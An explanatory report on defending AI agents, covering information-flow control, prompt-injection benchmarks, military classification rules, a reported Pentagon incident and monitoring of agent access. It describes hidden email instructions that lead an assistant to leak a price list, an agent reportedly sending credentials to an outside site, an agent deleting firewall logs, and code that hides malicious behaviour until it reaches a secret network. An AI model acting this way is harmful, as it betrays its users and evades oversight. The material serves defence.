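Every step of a leak can pass all these checks. Suppose the supplier emails Dana about the missing pumps and includes, in text she doesn't notice, an instruction for any assistant replying to forward her firm's confidential price list. Dana asks her assistant to answer the email. The assistant is allowed to read the price list because Dana can, and it is allowed to email this supplier because the task requires a reply.

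*Information-flow control* adds rules that follow data after the assistant has read it. A simple version gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, meaning that it comes from someone entitled to direct the assistant or from a source the firm relies on. The other records whether it is confidential. (Military systems have long used labels for secrecy.) When software combines two pieces of data, a and b, the labels of the result are

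trusted(result) = trusted(a) **and** trusted(b)

confidential(result) = confidential(a) **or** confidential(b)

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and confidential if any is confidential. When the assistant acts, it may send confidential data only to people entitled to it, and it may not use untrusted data to decide who receives a message or whether to transfer money.

| Step | Do ordinary permissions allow it? | Labels on the data |
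|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for a reply to the supplier | Yes | Trusted, not confidential |
| The assistant reads the supplier's email | Yes | Untrusted, not confidential |
| The assistant opens the price list | Yes | Trusted, confidential |
| The assistant drafts a reply containing the list | Yes | Untrusted, confidential |
| The assistant sends the reply to the supplier | Yes, but the flow rule refuses | Untrusted, confidential |

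The refusal comes at the last step because the supplier isn't entitled to confidential prices. Refusing to open the price list would also prevent the leak, but it would stop the assistant from using the list to answer Dana's own questions. If the email had instead asked the assistant to send the firm's public catalogue to a stranger, the confidentiality rule would have allowed it, but the trust rule would have blocked it because the recipient came from untrusted text.

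It's easy to label a file but much harder to label what a model writes after reading it. After opening the confidential price list, the assistant might retype the prices or hint at them in a sentence about discounts. If the tracking software can't determine which documents influenced a reply, the safe assumption is that all of them did. Every later reply is then labeled confidential, including one that only asks when the four pumps will arrive.

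CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, reduces this problem by dividing the work between two models. One model writes a short program from the user's request without reading any untrusted data. The other reads the data but can't call tools. For Dana's question about the pumps, the program might be:

```
email = read_email(from="supplier")
date  = reader_model("When will the other pumps arrive?", email)
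tell_user(date)
```

Ordinary software runs the program and tracks each value's origin and restrictions separately. Hidden text in the email can still make the reader model return the wrong date, but it can't add a line that opens the price list, because the program was written before anything read the email.

The drawback is that the first model needs a description of the data before the data arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the system needed a description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful. The paper treats writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job, which seems fair for a fixed set of tools. But they wouldn't help if Dana asked the assistant to "do whatever the supplier's email says", because the steps themselves would be in the untrusted text.

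The SecureClaw system keeps confidential data away from the planning model. When the assistant asks for an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the document and returns a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. The assistant can use the reference number to propose sending the invoice to someone. A policy check approves the exact request, including the recipient, and only a separate program called the executor can send the invoice. According to *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), changing the recipient after approval makes the request fail, because the executor recomputes a fingerprint of the whole request and it no longer matches.

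With this system, Dana's assistant couldn't retype the price list from a document it had never read. The summary is a deliberate exception and can include up to eight fields or items, so a short price list might appear in it almost in full unless the firm's rules for such documents exclude the prices.

### What the tests found

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and plants instructions in the data they read. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. Each arrow in the table goes from an agent's result without the defence to its result with it. Progent's AgentDojo task figures and CaMeL's results come from Singh and Srinivasa.

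| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, with GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | A proof of security, not a rate | 84% → 77% |
| SecureClaw, with GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| AC4A | Two case studies | Not measured | Not measured |

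Progent's results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer would rarely have to step in. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer an agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because a permission to book hotels covers both choices and no rule about tool calls would stop them.

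SecureClaw's results support controlling data as well as actions. Ma and Schmid compared it with a rival defence, Faramesh, and both stopped every attack in the ASB benchmark. On AgentLeak, a benchmark of leaks through an agent's answers and internal messages, information leaked in 94% of cases with Faramesh, the same as with no defence, and in 3% with SecureClaw. They expected this pattern from a system that guards actions but not what the model reads.

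GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer models resist planted instructions better, so the attack rates without a defence are mostly of historical interest. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent.

Fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite each planted instruction, using only information about which versions worked. One filter had blocked all the original attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. They singled out five defences that had kept the original attacks' success rate near zero on that agent, and the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. This is better evidence for Progent than its developers' own figures, because the attacks could be adapted to it.

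*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports less favourable results. On one set of tasks, Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks and completed 93.7% of the ordinary work. On another set, it blocked 97.7% but completed only 69.2%. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on the first set but completed only 31.0% of the work, far below the 77% in the table. The paper attributes this to CaMeL's strict isolation. But the tasks were different, and the researchers were promoting a competing system, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how much work CaMeL would complete at Dana's firm.

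Newer models still complete fewer tasks when access limits are enforced. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on delegated authority with Claude Sonnet 4.6 across 949 combinations of a task and an attack. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points under a strict version of the limits and by 8.6 under an interactive one.

The delay varies widely. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured Progent at about 1.2 times the running time of an undefended agent. In the Agent-Sentry comparison, Progent took 4.3 seconds per task and CaMeL took 26.6. The design of the tracking system also affects how much text the agent processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another labelling system, Fides, to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version processed as much text as an undefended agent, plus another 1.88 times that amount. The Fides version added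 29.6 times that amount because it gave the planning model the full history again at every step.

### Wrong labels, open paths and lost work

If someone saves the price list in the folder for public catalogues, the flow rule will let the assistant send it to anyone. Mistakes about trust are less obvious. Dana's firm would naturally label its own order system as trusted, but the system may have a notes field that suppliers can fill in. Text from that field needs an untrusted label, or a supplier could use it to give the assistant instructions.

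AC4A relies on similar labelling, which Sharma and Grossman consider its most significant practical limitation. They wrote a working configuration for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, but the configuration may no longer match the page if Microsoft redesigns it. AC4A leaves any part of a page that its configuration doesn't mention visible, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A redesign could therefore reveal the calendar to an agent with no permission to read it, and the agent's user would see no malfunction to report.

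Some actions bypass the checks. Users can add one version of Progent to an existing agent without changing the agent's code, but this version can't check the agent's built-in tools. SecureClaw's guarantees depend on every sensitive read and outside action passing through its trusted programs. If an employee installs a browser extension that can send messages by itself, the guarantees don't cover those messages.

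An attacker can also use the agent's answer to mislead the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent does not address attacks on an agent's text output. Hidden text on the supplier's page could make the assistant tell Dana that all 40 pumps arrived, without any forbidden tool call, and Dana might then approve the full invoice herself. Agents that work from a screen may also be shown a false image. In one test in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an attack that altered the pixels on a page got past checks of both the screenshot and the page's underlying code.

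Closing these gaps with stricter labels makes the assistant less useful. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before it reads untrusted data. Only 0.4% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it. Adding information-flow control cut that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 53% to 29%. Few firms would accept that loss in an assistant that reconciles orders, though some would in one that handles patient records. Dana can reduce the loss by giving precise instructions. Ma, Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent was reading determine its action, so a specific request makes her assistant safer before any rule applies.

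Firms also need a way to make exceptions. *Declassification* means releasing confidential data on purpose, and *endorsement* means letting untrusted data influence a protected decision. Without declassification, Dana's assistant could never send a customer a quotation based on the price list. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that rearranging how agents share information recovers only some of the lost usefulness, and identifies better declassification as the next step.

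An exception is safe only if the right person or program makes it. Zhou and Zhang consider a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Such a short answer leaves almost no room for hidden instructions, but a single "yes" from a source with no authority to approve the release would be enough to send out the confidential draft. For the price list, the firm could let the sales manager approve the quotation on a screen that shows the recipient and the exact prices and that the assistant can't control. It could also automatically allow quotations that contain only one customer's prices. That would save the manager's time, but somebody would have to keep the list of customers and their prices correct.

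## Keeping civilian assistants out of military systems

If a flow rule fails around the deployment plan, an enemy may learn where troops are going, which is more serious than a supplier learning some prices from Dana's firm. The US military therefore keeps classified material on separate networks instead of relying only on labels and checks within one network. Each person, piece of software and connection needs its own approval to get onto one of these networks.

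### Three networks and three approvals

Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classified information: confidential, secret and top secret. *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) falls below these levels but is still subject to legal limits on handling and release. The parts database that Dana uses holds CUI. The Defense Department has a separate network for each broad kind of material and gives each cloud service an "impact level" based on how sensitive its data may be.

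| Network | Most sensitive material | Link to the internet | Matching cloud rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRNet | CUI | Yes, behind heavy security | Impact Level 5 |
| SIPRNet | Secret | None | Impact Level 6 |
| JWICS | Top secret | None | Impact Level 7 |

SIPRNet and JWICS are both *air-gapped*, meaning isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. People still move files across an air gap by carrying them on discs or sending them through guarded links. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that Level 7 is only a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

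None of the three approvals can replace another. Suppose Dana's firm sponsors her for a secret clearance and she gets an account on SIPRNet. She can't use her assistant there, because nobody has tested it for that network. Even if the military later approves the same model for SIPRNet, the approval covers a copy on servers that the military controls, not the one Dana uses at the office. If somebody plugged her office computer into SIPRNet, a cleared person would be using an approved model, but the connection would join a secret network to the internet.

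Agencies also divide the material at each clearance level into *compartments*, subject areas that each require separate permission. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, says that an analyst who works on Iraq has no business reading covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology, whatever her clearance.

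Need to know narrows access further, but it is harder for software to check. Software can compare the compartment marked on a file with those listed in the analyst's account. But a person usually has to decide whether she needs a particular file, because that depends on what she is working on that week.

### Two rules for reading and writing

In 1973, MITRE researchers David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the military's practice into a mathematical model for the US Air Force. The model is still the standard formal version of mandatory access control.

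Every program and every file has a label, made up of a level L and a set of compartments C. One label *covers* another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments:

(L₁, C₁) covers (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

A program may read a file only if the program's label covers the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's label covers the program's:

read: label(program) covers label(file)

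write: label(file) covers label(program)

The second rule stops a highly cleared program from writing to a public file. Without it, a program could copy a secret plan into a public file, where anyone could read it without breaking the first rule. Bell and LaPadula also kept an ordinary access list for each file, which an organisation can use to enforce need to know.

The table applies the two label rules to Dana's assistant. CUI isn't a classification level, so the example treats the restriction on the parts database as a compartment. The example leaves out the firm's own commercial secrets.

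| Resource | Its label | Assistant with no compartments | Assistant with the parts compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's site; the firm's order system | Unclassified, no compartments | Read and write | Read only |
| Restricted parts database | Unclassified, {parts} | Write only | Read and write |
| Deployment plan | Secret, {deployment} | Write only | Neither |

With no compartments, the assistant can reconcile the order but can't look up a replacement pump. If the firm gives it the parts compartment, it can look up the pump but can't change the order any more, because people with no right to the parts database can read the order system. This is inconvenient, but a proposed change such as "use the newer model" might contain a restricted fact. The assistant could show Dana the answer on a screen that carries the parts label, and someone with the authority could decide whether the part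 number may go into the order. (In Dana's case the database's owner refuses agents, so the access list would stop the assistant anyway.)

The assistant can't read the deployment plan under either label. Even a secret clearance wouldn't let Dana read it, because "secret" with no compartments doesn't cover "secret, {deployment}".

The two rules let an unclassified program write to a secret file it cannot read because they protect secrecy, and text that moves up reveals nothing to the people below. But an assistant with write-only access to the deployment plan could still put a wrong number in it. Many systems therefore let a program write only to files with its own label, and the plan's access list should exclude the assistant in any case. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later reversed the two rules to protect accuracy, so that a less trusted program may not write to a more trusted file.

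### Why an agent can't return to public work with its memory

Suppose a military logistics office runs its own assistant on SIPRNet. The assistant reads the deployment plan and finds that the customer needs only 36 pumps because it is leaving four vehicles behind. The label on its session now has to cover everything it has read:

label(session) = (highest level read, all compartments read)

In this case the assistant's label is "secret, {deployment}", and the write rule forbids the assistant from sending the supplier anything. If the office moved the same assistant back to public work and reset its label to "unclassified" without clearing its memory, the label would be false.

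The assistant could reveal something about the plan without quoting it. If it stops asking about the four missing pumps, or tells the supplier there is no hurry, the supplier may work out that the customer's plans have changed. An instruction in the prompt to keep the plan secret wouldn't be reliable protection.

People often move between secret and public work. An officer can read a secret plan in the morning and phone a supplier in the afternoon. Bell and LaPadula's model allows this because it restricts programs and trusts cleared people not to repeat what they know. The government has some basis for that trust, since it has investigated the officer, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and a court can send her to prison if she leaks the plan. None of these safeguards works on an agent, which may also follow instructions that a stranger has put in text it reads.

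The safe method is to end the session and start a new one that doesn't contain the plan. The office has to erase the conversation and any notes the agent saved, files it cached or summaries it passed to another agent. Secure systems often delete questions and answers when a session ends, according to German. If the supplier has to know one fact, such as the new quantity, a person with the authority can release it.

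Clearing the session doesn't help if developers have trained the model on secrets. The Pentagon has discussed secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Each model would need its own label. A model trained on every compartment in an agency could safely serve only people admitted to all of them, and there may be no such person. Training a separate model for each set of permissions gets expensive quickly, because ten compartments allow up to 1,024 combinations.

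### The agent reported on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a personal AI agent had spent two months on a Pentagon network. Constantin (2026) relays the account in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* and adds that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified it.

According to WIRED's unnamed sources, a contractor for the consultancy Accenture connected a sensitive system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system runs on NIPRNet, holds CUI, and serves several intelligence agencies. The contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. With those credentials, it had an administrator's powers and could skip the usual sign-in checks. It went on to write code and save it to the system on the contractor's behalf.

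The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while using it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED didn't name the site but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk, because a flaw there could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. IBTimes UK points out that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

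Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It didn't say who investigated them, and IBTimes UK notes that the company didn't clarify whether it was denying that the connection and the transmission had happened. The Defense Department said it doesn't comment on the status of its networks or systems.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the account is right. Some outlets report it with more certainty than the evidence supports. TechRadar's *It's 100 percent a national security threat* describes the credential leak as confirmed, while other outlets write that the agent "appears" to have sent the credentials. According to The Vanguard USA, WIRED reported no sign that hackers had entered a classified or top-secret system.

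WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government. US defence contractors can have a legal duty to report some cyber incidents within 72 hours, including those that affect protected defence information or the systems that hold it. OpenAI had no such duty to Australia after the Medicare intrusion. Nobody has publicly established whether the US duty applied to the Accenture incident or whether the company broke it. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like the one described would certainly need reporting, but that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach.

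### Which controls would have applied

If the account is right, the contractor presumably had permission to work on the system. That was one of the three approvals, and the agent lacked the other two.

The first missing approval was for the software. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. The reports date the incident only to earlier in the year, so part of the two months may have come before the ban. Even before the ban, though, Claude's approved route onto military networks was through secure platforms run by Palantir and Amazon, which wouldn't have covered a personal account. A government computer that runs only listed programs would have blocked the agent. If the agent ran on the contractor's own laptop, the system should not have let the laptop connect.

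The connection also needed approval. Claude Code works on the user's files, but the model behind a personal account runs on outside servers. Whatever the agent read to write code presumably left NIPRNet, even if nothing reached the high-risk site.

Least privilege would have reduced the damage. A coding agent can usually work on a test copy with no real data and propose changes for someone else to install. This agent reportedly had administrative access to a *production environment*, the live system that people depend on. The agent also used the contractor's login, so the system couldn't have limited its access separately from the contractor's.

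Administrative access is a particular problem for mandatory rules because an administrator who can create servers and change settings may be able to open a new route out of the system. Someone else has to control the labels and the outgoing connections.

Bell and LaPadula's write rule would have forbidden the transmission, since a public website isn't cleared to receive a map labelled as CUI. A filter that allows outgoing traffic only to listed addresses is simpler and has much of the same effect. But the agent needed the internet to do its work, so the list couldn't have been empty. It's unclear from the reports whether the high-risk site was part of the contractor's coding tools, but if it was, somebody might well have put it on the list. Whoever keeps such a list has to compare it with published warnings like NIST's. The filter also wouldn't stop the agent from sending a password to a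 permitted site, so passwords should be kept in a separate store.

When WIRED asked Anthropic about the incident, the company pointed to its usage policy, which forbids users from bypassing authentication or monitoring without permission. Like a rule in a prompt, a usage policy can't block a connection, but it may give Anthropic grounds to close the user's account once the company learns of the violation.

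### Facts that add up and code that moves up

Triner told WIRED that a network map can help an attacker find the important machines and see how they connect. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that details that look unclassified can reveal classified information when combined. US Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately.

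Bell and LaPadula's labels don't account for what unclassified items can reveal in combination. If an agent has read only unclassified items, its session is labeled unclassified too. Suppose Dana's assistant reads one order for 36 pumps, another for cold-weather seals, and a third with a delivery address at a northern port. None of the orders is secret, but together they may show that a unit of a certain size is about to go somewhere cold.

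A planner could combine the same facts, but she would rarely have a reason to compare orders unrelated to her task. If her team has 200 open orders, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and an agent could compare them all in a few minutes. The task grant helps because an assistant that may read only the pump order can't compare it with other orders. For wider tasks, the firm could limit how many orders an agent reads in a session, or keep it from reading quantities and destinations together.

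Choosing which facts to keep apart is harder. The choice depends on what the military is trying to hide, and Dana's firm doesn't know that. The customer would have to tell the firm which combinations to avoid, and that list would itself be a hint about the plan.

Approved tools don't remove the problem. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, argues that people's security discipline erodes once uploading files and asking questions feels ordinary. It cites peer-reviewed research in which users often disclosed more to a conversational AI than to humans or in questionnaires. It is less clear whether soldiers and defence staff behave the same way, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies even when every upload is within the rules.

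Code creates a different risk because developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. Williams warned that a program could run normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious on a secret one. A line or two of code would be enough to check which network the program is on and keep it running normally until it has moved.

The write rule permits the move because information is travelling up. Once the program is on SIPRNet, the air gap makes it hard to send secrets out, but the program could delete or change them, or hide them in a file that somebody later carries down. Biba's reversed rule deals with this better, because it keeps code from a less trusted source out of a more trusted system until someone with the authority vouches for it. That person can't rely on the test results from NIPRNet, and has to read the code or run it on a copy that looks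 to the program like SIPRNet.

In the reported case, nobody has suggested that the agent wrote anything malicious or that its code went to a classified network. But if it did save its work under the contractor's name for two months, a reviewer checking the agent's code might have to go through everything the contractor saved in that time.

### How approved models get in

The approved route for unclassified work is GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department meant it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok joined it on 31 August 2026.

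All three have cleared Impact Level 5, so people may use them with CUI, though Navy guidance still bars personally identifiable and health information. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), a former defence official said that preparing a model for the platform requires security testing involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. OpenAI says data on the platform stays within the government's environment and doesn't train its public or commercial models.

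An OpenAI official suggested reconciling supply and maintenance information as one use, which is close to Dana's job. If the military gave her an account, she could use it to ask about restricted part numbers instead of pasting them into a public chatbot. The account wouldn't give her firm's own assistant access to NIPRNet.

Approving the models also doesn't determine what each agent built on them may access. Users of the platform deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in its first five months, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, an announcement by the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The announcement presents this number as a sign of success and gives no details about the agents' permissions.

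Classified networks need separate agreements. In February 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement for GenAI.mil and said it would need another to expand to classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7 with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon didn't specify when their models would be available.

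The agreements cover "lawful operational use", but the public knows little else about them. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the department had given neither Congress nor the public meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She asked for the full contracts and for the department's reasons for choosing Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The department may have good reason to keep some technical limits from the public, but that doesn't explain why members of Congress couldn't see them.

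In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes Claude's earlier use on classified systems as closer to that of a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and appeared only in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment.

Once a model is on a classified network, each user still has to be kept within her own compartments. The usual method is retrieval, in which the model looks documents up instead of learning them in training. For an analyst who works on Iraq, German describes it roughly like this:

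1. The agency puts documents related to her tasks into a secure library.
2. She asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf, and the system searches that library.
3. The system passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers.
4. The model writes an answer, and the system deletes the exchange when the session ends.

If the user asks about secret sources in China, the system finds nothing, because her library has no documents about them and the model was never trained on any. This also solves the problem of the model remembering secrets, since they stay in the library and each new session starts without them.

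The method depends on documents being sorted correctly. A report on Chinese missiles sold to Iraq could belong in two libraries, and if a clerk files the whole document in the wrong one, the system will show no error and will quote it to people who shouldn't see it. German's account also relies heavily on companies that sell these systems. One of them, Ask Sage, has 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 US government agencies, which is evidence of demand but not of how often the separation fails.

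Approval in one place doesn't carry over to another, even within one government. Poulson reports in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that the Federal Communications Commission restarted a pilot of Claude for sensitive but unclassified work while Claude was barred from the Pentagon's supply chain. Allied governments also decide for themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic after May, for training and software licences, though these don't show whether Claude runs on any classified Australian network. Unlike the US, the UK has no "confidential" level, only official, secret and top secret, so a system that shares files between the two countries needs an agreed translation before it can compare labels.

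### A cleared supervisor who can't judge the work

A common safeguard for AI agents is to have a person with a security clearance approve their actions. The Pentagon's cloud used a similar arrangement for human workers for about a decade, which ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* described in 2025.

Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems that held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The department's rules barred foreigners from accessing such data, so Microsoft paired each engineer with a "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance. The engineer opened a support ticket, met the escort on a video call and sent over the commands. The escort then typed them into the government's system.

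The escorts had the right clearances, but many lacked the skill to tell what the commands did. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and the work paid barely more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said the escorts would have no idea if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious.

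Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that a separate internal review checked requests. Erickson also thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica found no known attack by an engineer working through an escort, though such an attack would be hard to notice, for the reason the escorts gave. Days after the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

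An agent could easily take the engineer's place. A cleared officer would approve each of the agent's commands before it reached the classified system, but her clearance would only show that she can keep a secret, and she might not understand the scripts she was approving. Her job would probably be harder than the escorts' was, because an agent can write a 300-line script in the time an engineer takes to explain a short one.

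The military could assign engineers with clearances, but there are few of them and they cost far more than the minimum wage. It can also make the approvals easier to judge by limiting the agent to a list of fixed commands. An officer who has never programmed can then check whether "restart server 12" matches the ticket. Anything not on the list, including every script, would go to someone who can read it.

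## Monitoring, testing and withdrawing access

Even if Dana's firm gives her assistant the right permissions on its first day, they might not fit six months later. An administrator might add a permission for an urgent task and forget to remove it, a developer might connect a new tool, or Dana might change teams. The firm therefore has to keep checking what the assistant can reach and what it does there, and it needs a quick way to revoke access.

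The main official advice on monitoring, testing and withdrawing agents' access is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Its recommendations, which are not binding, include using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

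In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed these actions.

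### What each agent can reach

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles. The organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The comparison can reveal an unregistered agent, or a registered agent that no longer runs but whose key still works. It won't reveal an agent that uses an employee's login, as the contractor's agent reportedly did on NIPRNet.

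The firm should generate the inventory from the rules its systems currently enforce. A list of roles isn't enough, because the role "order-reconciler" keeps the same name after an administrator adds a payment permission to it. The inventory should also include whatever the agent can reach by asking other agents. The firm can then compare the inventory with the logs. The table makes this comparison for the seven operations in the ceiling on Dana's assistant, using invented figures.

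| Operation | Uses in 90 days | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | 2,140 | Keep |
| Propose a change to a line | 310 | Keep |
| Read a supplier's delivery history | 95 | Keep |
| Add a note | 88 | Keep |
| Message a supplier | 41 | Keep, after checking who received the messages |
| Export open orders | 0 | Remove |
| Look up a restricted part | 0, with 26 refusals | Remove |

The reviewer can remove the part lookup without affecting the assistant, since the database's owner refuses agents anyway. It is less clear whether the export is still needed. Dana's team may use it once a year for a stock count, which 90 days of logs wouldn't show. The reviewer can ask the team, or remove the permission and restore it if someone complains.

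Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope calls this gradual widening "authority drift". He attributes it to agents that inherit the access of systems they connect to, developers who add tools to solve immediate problems, and the convenience of broad permissions. He thinks an inventory from launch day is of little use three months later. A quarterly review seems a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever someone adds a tool or changes the model.

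Kovalsky also calls knowing what an agent can reach "a named federal security requirement", which overstates a set of recommendations. He supports his case with a May 2026 Market Connections survey, sponsored by Netskope, of 275 IT and security leaders in US civilian and defence agencies. Only 11% said AI was fully integrated into their agency's *zero trust* architecture, an approach that checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already on the network. In the same survey, 24% reported high or complete visibility into the program-to-program calls through which agents act. But 78% agreed that agencies should manage AI agents within zero trust and not as exceptions to it.

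The sponsor sells security products, so it benefits if agencies look unprepared. The figures also count people's opinions of their own agencies, and none measures whether an agency can list what its AI agents can reach. Kovalsky's claim that few agencies can produce such a list is an inference, though it may well be right.

### A record of every operation

For each operation, the log should identify the person, the agent, the grant and the action:

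```
10:42:07  person=dana   agent=order-assistant   grant=7731
          action=propose-line-change   resource=pump-order
          old=40   new=36   result=allowed
```

The firm should log refused requests too. If the assistant is refused payroll records 15 times while counting pumps, it hasn't done any damage, but hidden text or a bad plan probably caused the requests. The firm should also log changes to permissions. Otherwise an investigator can find out that the permission ceiling allowed a payment, but not who added payments to the ceiling.

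The system that carries out an operation should write the log entry, and the agent should not be able to change it. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

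An agent that makes 20 calls a minute produces 9,600 log entries in an eight-hour day, far more than anyone will read. Hospitals have had this problem for years. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one system at the University of Michigan's hospitals logged over 4 million accesses to records in a week. It proposes having software find a reason for each access, such as an appointment, so that people need to examine only the unexplained ones.

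This should be easier for agents, because each entry has a grant number and software can check whether the grant covers the action. But an entry can match its grant and still be wrong. The change from 40 pumps to 36 would pass this check, so the firm also needs to review a sample of the entries that pass.

In July, ASD (2026) recommended alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt an agent. Alerts alone may be too slow. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, argues in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that autonomous software lacks the natural pauses of human work. If an employee takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent can make 200 more calls. The firm could have its software restrict the assistant to read-only access after, say, three refused requests in a row, and let a person decide what to do next. A false alarm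 would then delay some changes without stopping all of the assistant's work.

### The arithmetic of withdrawal

Suppose Dana moves to another team at noon and loses her planning role while her assistant is partway through a long job. The assistant makes 20 calls a minute, and its token is valid until one o'clock. If the order system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the assistant can make 20 × 60 = 1,200 more calls after Dana has lost the right to them. If the token had only 5 minutes left, the assistant could make 100.

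In general,

calls after withdrawal ≤ calls per minute × minutes until the next check of the person's role

| Next check of Dana's role | Longest wait | Most calls the assistant can make |
|---|---|---|
| When a 60-minute token expires | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| When a 5-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 100 |
| When a saved decision expires | 30 seconds | 10 |
| On every call | None | None, apart from a call already running |

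A short-lived token helps only if the authorization server rechecks Dana's role before issuing the next one. If the server renews tokens automatically, the assistant can keep its access indefinitely, five minutes at a time. And if the server receives personnel changes only once a night, even a check on every call will keep finding Dana's old role for up to a full day, or 28,800 calls.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking identity and authorization centrally for each request. In their example of what can happen otherwise, an attacker compromises one component of a customer-support agent. The agent still relies on saved decisions, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a fresh check.

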